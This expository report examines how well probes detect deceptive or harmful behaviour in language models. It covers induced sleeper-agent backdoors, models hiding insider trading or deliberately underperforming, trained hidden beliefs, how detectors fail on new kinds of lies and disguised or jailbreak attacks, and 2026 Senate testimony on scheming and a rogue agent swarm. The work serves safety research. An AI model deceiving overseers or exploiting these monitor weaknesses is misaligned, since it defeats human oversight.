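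Anthropic then checked whether the result was too good. The method found nothing in a copy of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, as it should. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, as long as the questions had a clear factual answer. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. Most of the random directions did badly, and picking the best of 1,000 overstates how well they work. Even so, a random direction contains no information about deception, so the best one's success suggests that the two kinds of prompt were unusually easy to tell apart.

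Further analysis found that, in the model's middle layers, the biggest difference among the coding questions was whether they would trigger the planted behaviour. Anthropic wrote that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the behaviour, and might not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own. It added that its sleeper agent research "provides little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like" if they arose naturally.

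### Apollo's induced lies

In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They then cut off the end of each statement and trained a probe on the last few remaining tokens, so the words were the same in both versions and only the instruction differed.

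The researchers tested the probe on scenarios in which the model deceived someone, for example by hiding insider trading from its manager or deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers called probes promising but said they did not yet perform well enough to serve as a robust defence.

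The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat replies, such as recipes. The probe may give higher deception scores to honest replies about fraud, or from a model playing a trader, and could wrongly flag more than 1% of them.

The catch rate also depended on an error in the code. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the study in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce its results only by following the released code where it differed from the described method. The method set the threshold using the average score of each harmless reply, but the code used the pooled scores of all the individual tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as described, the catch rate on a test of role-playing fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold had therefore probably been too low, flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues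 had themselves noted that the choice of threshold was unstable.

### Whether probes work on other kinds of deception

Cooney and colleagues also compared lies encouraged by a model's instructions with lies learned in training. For the first kind, they tested 31 open models on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that induced lying. Detection was generally better on more capable models.

For the second kind, the researchers trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One believed that the user was a woman. It chose feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but claimed to have no information when the user asked whether it knew their gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

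The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
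| Classifier using unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained lies, Apollo's probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, which is why its AUROC was 0.75. But the threshold, which had been set using ordinary chat, no longer fell between the two groups, so the probe's yes-or-no answers were close to guesswork. Researchers could choose a better threshold if they had labelled examples of the new lies, but a company watching for a kind of deception it has never seen would have none.

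Apollo's probe was again at chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender, so it failed to detect this type of lie whether the model had been trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors might still help auditors as one tool among several, but could not support confident claims about what a model believes. A safety case might need such a claim, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. The 13 models were all versions of two closely related Qwen models, and the researchers had not trained any of them to evade the detectors, so results could be better or worse for other models.

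More varied training data may help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blamed the failures of probes in Google's Gemma 3 models on narrow training data. Probes trained on several writing styles reached average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. However, a new writing style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on more varied examples, it improved on some models and got worse on others, and the median fell slightly.

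*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Picking the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032. Picking the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but that choice relied on the test results. A company could get the larger benefit only if it knew in advance what kind of deception to expect.

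*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. The model was small and there were 12 facts per subject. The lies also shared a prompt template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template, which could explain the perfect score.

### What counts as deception

All these tests require someone to decide which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something. Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo study.

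Strategic deception is hard to tell from reflex. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent believes, while a stick insect deceives predators without any plan. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the insect. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents, and note that the probe study itself suggests a conditioned reflex.

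Role-play creates another ambiguity, because a model that lies in character may not intend to mislead anyone real. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. Apollo's insider-trading scenario also gives the model a role, as a trading bot called Alpha.

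A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini believed this, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a lie detector should not flag it.

Published data can contain many labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, in which models answer questions on dangerous topics. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 13% of the samples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The checker may have been wrong in some cases, but error rates near these would make a detector's score hard to interpret.

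For their own 13 models, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. This gave them more reliable labels but limited the test to lies that a reader of the chain of thought could already find. This is partly why a language model that judged honesty by reading the chain of thought scored 0.82 on these models. The test cannot cover cases where the written reasoning reveals nothing, which is where a probe would be most valuable.

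Smith and colleagues leave open whether probes will work on strategic deception. A probe trained on simple lies might work on sophisticated ones, but nobody can yet show that it does. They also think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in ordinary use.

### Rare deception and false alarms

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. How many of its alarms are correct depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, t the share of deceptive replies caught and f the false positive rate, then:

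Share of alarms that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Statisticians call this share precision. The table applies the formula to a million replies.

| Deceptive replies per million | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row resembles a typical test set, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies. The last row may be closer to everyday use, though nobody knows the real rate of deceptive replies. The probe is equally good in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that precision, unlike summaries such as AUROC, varies with how common the target is.

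Correcting the threshold in Apollo's study makes little difference to this problem. At a catch rate of 73.2%, the last figure in the table falls from 0.9% to 0.7%, but the probe misses 27 of the 100 deceptive replies instead of five.

Precision depends much more on the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be correct when one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe could flag at most about one honest reply in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that it met this standard, testers would need about 32,000 honest replies without a false alarm, and those replies would have to resemble those in actual use.

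*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against attempts to deceive people, gives a similar example. A defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions through. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of the interactions it blocks are attacks. The paper recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true one is rarely known precisely. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where attacks make up a larger share.

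#### When false alarms are cheap

A precision below 1% can be acceptable if an alarm only triggers another check. In the last row of the table, the probe flags about 10,100 of the million replies, so a slower but more accurate detector has to examine only about 1% of the total. Suppose that detector catches 90% of the lies it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 86 lies and 100 honest replies remain flagged, and 46% of the final alarms are correct. If the same honest replies confuse both detectors, the improvement is smaller.

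False alarms do more harm when they lead directly to a penalty. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies the use of lie detectors in training language models. In one arrangement, the detector sends suspicious replies to a more careful and expensive labeller, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check. In another, flagged replies automatically receive a negative reward. Honest replies flagged by mistake get the same penalty as lies, which distorts the training data.

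### Probes in Google's Gemini

Google uses probes in publicly available versions of Gemini, though to detect users who want help with cyberattacks rather than to detect deception. Experts can usually label such requests without knowing what a model believes, which avoids much of the difficulty of labeling deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes.

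Results still varied greatly between test sets. The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages over the whole prompt, with the design the researchers chose for further experiments.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Chosen design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.69% | 8.58% |
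| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks developed over several messages missed | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Attacks that a language model had disguised missed | 47.56% | 42.46% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The simple probe averaged over the whole text, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmful request was too small a part of the text to affect the average much. The chosen design averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

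The researchers summarise each detector with a single weighted error rate, which was 2.64% for the chosen design. They weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests. The weighting makes sense for choosing a threshold, but someone who saw only the 2.64% would not guess that the probe missed over two-fifths of the disguised attacks.

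Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. It cost about one-fiftieth as much as having Flash check everything. The researchers warned that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

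### How later texts report the deception results

The figures from Anthropic and Apollo have since appeared in several kinds of text. Cooney and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both cite the Apollo study. A web page by OwnYourAI, which advises businesses on AI, discusses the Anthropic study, as does a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The table shows whether each text mentions the population tested, the false positive rate and the fact that researchers had induced the behaviour.

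| Text | Study | Test population | False positive rate | Artificial origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Apollo | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Kramár and colleagues | Apollo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OwnYourAI | Anthropic | Partly kept | Absent | Kept |
| LessWrong post | Anthropic | Partly kept | Absent | Hinted at |

Cooney and colleagues had the most reason to be exact because they were repeating the study. They report the share of lies the probe caught, give the 1% false positive rate, and specify that the lies were prompted.

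In a survey of earlier research, Kramár and colleagues cite the study as showing that probes can "reliably detect" several things, including "latent deceptive intent". They leave out all the conditions and the numbers. Unfamiliarity with the research can't explain this, because Chughtai co-wrote both papers. Two months earlier, he had also argued, with Smith and Nanda (who also co-wrote the Gemini paper), that nobody could yet test a detector on strategic deception. Kramár and colleagues describe their own probes far more carefully. Surveys of earlier work give each study only a few words, and this one appeared before Cooney and colleagues published their correction.

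OwnYourAI explains that the sleeper agents were "intentionally trained to behave maliciously", so its readers learn where the behaviour came from. But it claims that the probes detect the intent to misbehave "with over 99% accuracy (as measured by AUROC)", and AUROC does not measure accuracy. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Anthropic's main result was an AUROC with no fixed threshold, so the company could not simply have copied a false positive rate from it. It is also doubtful that the probes detected "intent" if the model was only following a reflex.

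The LessWrong post gives no figures. It calls Anthropic's research an important step in detecting sleeper agents, then reports that a newer paper "challenges the conclusion" because simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. Anthropic had drawn no conclusion about this and had called it an open question, which the newer result helps to answer. The result looks like a refutation because the post omits Anthropic's condition.

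Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites no probe scores in the main text of his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, although they would have supported his case for studying the inside of AI models. He does use the word "reliably", but to describe Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

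## The claim to governments that the "black box" problem was resolved

People call an AI model a "black box" because nobody can fully trace how it reaches its answers. In 2023, well before Amodei set his goal for 2027, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden and to a House of Lords committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Martin Casado, one of its partners, made the same claim to the US Senate. The firm did not say which advancements it meant.

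### The sentence and the policy it supported

The letter to Biden dates from early November 2023, days after he signed an executive order on AI. The firm feared that the order would restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and about a dozen others, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* This is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both men are prominent critics of the AI industry, but the sentence they quote from the letter closely matches what Casado told the Senate a month later.

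In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, written for a Senate forum on the risks of AI on 6 December, Casado (2023) compared open-source software to peer review. He argued that thousands of outsiders read the code and find its flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". He acknowledged that supporters of safety guidelines often point to the black box nature of AI models, but said that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He gave no reference for this claim, although he had opened the statement by asking for decisions grounded in facts and data.

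Casado's argument depends on that answer. A programmer can work out much of what ordinary software will do by reading its source code. A company that releases an AI model publishes billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave. Unless researchers have solved the black box problem, the thousands of outsiders can learn very little from those numbers.

He could have made the weaker argument that openness helps researchers work on the problem. Outsiders can run experiments on an open model that they cannot run on a closed one, and much of the research on deception probes used open models for this reason. But the problem would still be unresolved, so this argument would not have undermined the case for safety rules.

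The surviving extracts from Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords, closely follow Casado's statement, so the firm seems to have adapted one text for both countries.

| Casado to the US Senate | Andreessen Horowitz to the House of Lords |
|---|---|
| "America's place as a technological beacon" | "the U.K.s place as a technological beacon" |
| AI's economic benefits depend on companies "within the U.S." | AI's economic benefits depend on companies "within the U.K." |
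| "America's AI endeavors are intertwined with our democratic fabric" | "the U.K.'s AI endeavors are intertwined with its democratic fabric" |

The same firm made the claim in all three places, though an official who saw all three might have thought it was a common view in the industry. The signatures on the letter showed less support for the claim than they appeared to, as Carmack later made clear.

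### What researchers had shown by then

The best-known result of that autumn in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023. The researchers were working on the problem that a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. They trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of one layer as a sum of "features":

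x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the layer's list of 512 activations, b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The training penalises large values of f, so only a few features are active at a time. The researchers found more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to one recognisable kind of text, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

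The model was a Transformer with a single layer, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, released three years earlier, has 96. Anthropic said in its announcement that the next challenge was to apply the method to models many times larger and more complicated. Even in the small model, a list of active features describes what the network is representing at one point but does not explain how it gets from a question to an answer, which is what people usually mean when they complain of a black box.

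A writer could get from this result to the firm's claim only by omitting the model's size and writing as if naming some of its features explained its conclusions. The firm may have done this, but nobody has shown that it did. The text cites no source, so any link to this paper or another is a guess.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Senate a more accurate account on the same day and at the same forum as Casado. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), he wrote that researchers hoped Anthropic's interpretability research might "eventually" allow something like a code review of a model, to find unsafe features or give strong guarantees of safety. He called this "a very difficult problem" but was optimistic about it. He cited an understanding of how models memorise and copy as an example of progress. Kaplan claimed far less for his company's research than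 Casado claimed for the whole industry, even though he had a commercial interest in making that research sound successful.

Lack of space does not explain the difference. Participants could submit up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Kaplan used eight footnotes. Casado could have limited his claim to very small models in a few words, but that would have ruined his argument, since nobody was proposing to regulate one-layer models.

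*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists 15 outside participants, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Several participants could therefore have corrected Casado, but the forum met behind closed doors, so the public cannot tell whether anyone did.

### What the Lords concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, treats the problem as unsolved. The committee explained that people call these models black boxes because it is "not always possible to trace exactly" how an input leads to an output, and added that researchers were trying to improve this. It also listed the difficulty of interpreting black-box processes as one reason it was unclear how quickly language models should be used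 in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure. The committee thought some improvement in interpretability was highly likely within three years.

The committee had read the firm's submission, because its members cited it on subjects other than opacity. They used the firm's evidence on the risks of losing commercial ground to countries with different values, and quoted the firm's warning that large AI companies could become a "government-protected cartel". On opacity, they relied on other sources, including the charity Sense about Science, the Royal Statistical Society, Microsoft and Google.

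Few readers have the committee's resources. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and had Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, as its adviser. That evidence and advice could easily outweigh one firm's false statement. But neither passage on opacity mentions that a submission had claimed the opposite, so anyone who goes on to read the firm's evidence gets no warning from the report.

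### The admissions and the missing correction

Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was not true, according to If Anyone Builds It. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter he had signed and called the sentence "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue." The journalist Garrison Lovely publicised both admissions in 2024.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct the record. They are not neutral, and they might have missed a private correction, but a public one would have been easy to find. Casado's statement on Senator Schumer's website still contains the original sentence, and an official who has only the letter would not see the admission on social media.

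Carmack's explanation also suggests how so many well-known people could sign a letter containing a false technical claim. He cared about the letter's conclusion on open-source AI, not its sentence on interpretability. Other signatories may have read the letter the same way, though only Carmack is on record as saying so. Readers who took the signatures as a technical endorsement would have been assuming that the signatories had checked the claim, which at least one had not.

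Progress since then has not made the claim true. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a late 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, using a small Llama model that wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the network were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

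Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies were still not using AI in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings because they could not fully set limits on how it behaves. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, opacity was a legal barrier because the law requires an explanation of each decision.

### The argument over blame

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published a much larger study, which found interpretable features in one of its commercial models. The same day the researcher Stephen Casper (scasper on the forum LessWrong) argued in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic oversold this kind of research. He wrote that how the company presented its results "seems to have led" to a claim in a policy memo that interpretability was solved. A reader, Cody Rushing, took that claim to be the Andreessen Horowitz sentence, and Casper did not dispute it.

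Casper objected mainly to headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which he thought much broader than the evidence. Earlier that month he had published ten predictions about what the new study would achieve, and he judged that it had met three. Those it missed included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as rival methods could.

Rushing thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo. He conceded that the company might overstate how useful its research was for safety, but said it had made clear that interpretability was far from solved. He quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, telling the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", and cited the study's caveat that it was unclear whether its measures captured what the researchers cared about. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability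 team, agreed with Rushing and accused the firm behind the memo of "bald faced lies to major governments".

Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair". He still thought that when officials believe a problem is solved, researchers have to ask where the belief came from, and he expected that headlines like Anthropic's had contributed to it.

The dates weaken the examples on both sides. The firm wrote to Biden more than six months before the headline Casper criticised appeared, so that headline cannot have misled it. Rushing's quotations also come from May 2024, so they cannot show what Anthropic had told the public in 2023.

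Casper's case is stronger if he relies on the October 2023 announcement, which he also mentioned. In it, Anthropic said that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models was now engineering rather than science. A hurried reader could take that to mean the scientific problem was solved. The timing fits the letter to Biden, which came a month later, but it fits the Lords submission only if the firm wrote it in the autumn or later. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* gives the period for submitting evidence as July to September 2023, before the Anthropic paper came out, while Yudkowsky and Soares place the submission after the letter. The firm may have submitted late.

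Rushing's conclusion also has better support than the quotations he chose. Anthropic's 2023 announcement said that the method had yet to be scaled up from a small model, and Kaplan told senators in December that the problem was very difficult. Anyone who had read either would have known that Anthropic did not consider the problem solved. Casper's complaint about the company's publicity also supports this conclusion, since he said that Anthropic always announces exciting progress and then adds that more is needed before interpretability is solved.

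In a comment quoted in If Anyone Builds It, Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". The documents support this. The claim was wrong by a wide margin, and a co-founder of a leading company contradicted it at the same forum. LeCun's signature counts against Nanda's view, because he is one of the most distinguished researchers in the field, but signing a letter about open-source AI is weak evidence that he had considered one sentence in it.

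The statement was a lie only if the people who wrote it knew at the time that it was false. Casado's later admission does not show what he believed in December 2023, and Carmack's case shows that at least one person put his name to the sentence through carelessness. The firm repeated a convenient claim to two governments without checking it, and it is responsible for that whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

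Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, took a position between Casper's and Nanda's. He thought other people had systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability research, and that the company could do more to prevent this. Another commenter suggested that researchers write with hostile readers in mind, but recognised that this might take more effort than it was worth. Sumner and colleagues' findings on press releases make Greenblatt's view plausible in general, since exaggerated news stories mostly followed exaggerated releases. But no wording can stop writers from misstating results they haven't read, and nothing shows that Andreessen Horowitz read Anthropic's.

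### Testimony that detection is getting worse

Senators heard a very different claim on 30 September 2026, at a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents after the breach of Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, testified about scheming. Apollo summarized his evidence in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), writing that the tools for detecting misaligned AI "are degrading" and that there are four steps to take "before models learn to hide deception".

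Describing the tools as degrading keeps a condition that "resolved" would remove. It implies that the tools still work to some extent and that their results depend on properties of the models that can change. A senator could ask how much worse the tools had become, on which models, and how anyone knew. Shortening the claim to "nobody can detect deceptive AI" would be wrong, just as it was wrong to shorten years of unfinished research to "solved".

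Other evidence supports the direction of the claim. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The institute is part of the British government and does not sell monitoring tools, whereas Apollo offers one.

Hobbhahn was less careful with one of his figures. He wrote that Claude "leads 26%" of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. When Anthropic published that estimate in September 2026, it noted that its own models had made the ratings, but Hobbhahn left this out. A few lines away, he did keep the condition on another figure, a 52-fold speedup, by specifying that the task was to speed up the code for training a small model.

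#### Five minutes and a longer text

Witnesses at these hearings speak briefly and submit a longer written statement. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces the "five minute talk" that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave at the same hearing, and links to his full testimony. Five minutes allows about 750 words at an ordinary speaking pace, so a witness has to choose which conditions to say aloud.

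Some qualifications take only a few words. Kokotajlo told the senators it was unclear when companies would automate AI research, and that he "personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028", which made clear that the estimate was his own. Elsewhere he lost a distinction when he described the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face as about a thousand strong. METR's investigation in August 2026 had found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

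METR's president also testified, telling the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Separating observation from prediction in this way helps listeners who will remember only part of what they hear to know which kind of claim they are remembering.

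Reporters then choose which parts of the hearing to cover, and they tend to follow the senators. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, began with a lawsuit against OpenAI and moved on to the chairman, Josh Hawley, who asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, focused on Hawley's case for liability and Painter's call for companies to disclose more. Krishnan also reported that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because people cannot supervise so much activity in detail, but did not mention Hobbhahn, another witness, who had warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

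## Whether stating assumptions changes what readers and writers do

Kaplan told senators in 2023 that interpretability was a very difficult problem, while Casado told them that the industry had solved it. Accurate wording may not change what readers believe or what writers are willing to assert. Researchers have tested its effects in health news, official statistics, climate forecasts and paid advice. None of these experiments used AI safety claims, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

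### Caveats in press releases

Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated news mostly followed exaggerated press releases, which suggests that careful releases might lead to careful news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent them 312 releases on health research just before publication. For each release, the researchers chose at random whether to suggest one of two changes, both, or only a trivial change of wording.

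The first change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. A release could use the wording "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" if the study had only observed people, but "drinking wine increases cancer risk" required an experiment. The second change added a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. The offices could reject either suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which suggestions they had made for each release.

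| In the news story | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Published release had the feature | Published release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare the randomised groups, and only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The last two columns compare releases by what they contained when published. Those differences are much larger, but the offices chose which releases to word carefully, so other features of those releases might explain them.

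The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were already cautious, and the offices accepted only 41% of the suggestions for headlines, 60% for main claims and 59% for added statements. In the final releases, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups that received that suggestion, compared with 82% in the others.

Caution did not measurably reduce coverage. Releases led to news 55% of the time, whether or not the researchers had suggested matching their claims to the evidence. Published releases with a statement about cause and effect led to news more often than those without one (66% compared with 52%). The researchers had not expected this and proposed testing whether such statements make a release seem more credible.

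Even so, four out of five news stories left out a caveat that was in the press release. Cautious wording in the main claim carried over more often. For observational studies, 64% of stories had a cautious main claim when the release did and 34% when it did not, a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference for a separate caveat was 19 points. The trial was not designed to compare the two, but the figures suggest that a condition is more likely to reach readers if it is part of the main claim.

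The trial also provides some evidence about writers. Explicit caveats in releases on observational studies rose from under 10% in 2014 and 2015 to over 30% in the drafts, before the researchers had suggested anything. The offices may have changed because they knew they were in a trial, or joined because they were already changing. Bratton and colleagues, who had found a similar improvement, believed that most exaggeration comes from trying to be clear and striking, not from trying to mislead. If so, many writers would accept a more careful sentence when offered one.

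### Limitations sections for expert readers

Readers can see a caveat without changing their minds. For *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014), Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read the abstract of a systematic review, which combines the results of earlier studies. Every abstract concluded that a treatment worked. Half the clinicians saw a version with a limitations section, typically 27 words naming two weaknesses, such as small samples or a lack of blinding.

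The clinicians' average confidence in the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it. The trial was large enough to make it unlikely that the section lowers confidence by a full point, but a smaller drop remains possible. The group without the section happened to include more people with training in clinical epidemiology (67% compared with 51%), which could have hidden a small effect if training makes readers more sceptical.

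These readers were already doubtful and may have assumed that the studies had the usual weaknesses. An official who doesn't know the usual weaknesses of AI evaluations might learn more from a similar section than they did. Yavchitz and colleagues called for tests with less expert readers.

### Uncertainty and trust

Scientists and officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

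In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and such sentences lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentences reduced it slightly.

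The BBC readers saw a real story about the unemployment rate. Those who read that it was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number but did not affect their trust in its source.

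These averages can hide disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

A small loss of trust may also be the right response, since someone who had assumed a figure was exact should rely on it less after learning that it is not. But the participants did not seem to use all the information they had. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. They noticed the uncertainty but not its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with.

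The experiments also tested only one kind of uncertainty, the possible error in a number. An assumption in a safety claim is closer to what the researchers call indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number. They left indirect uncertainty for future research.

### How readers interpret probability words

Readers can also misjudge a qualifier that is kept unchanged. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to certain probability words. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported how people in 24 countries understood these words. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority gave "very likely" its official meaning,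 and the vast majority took it to mean about 70%.

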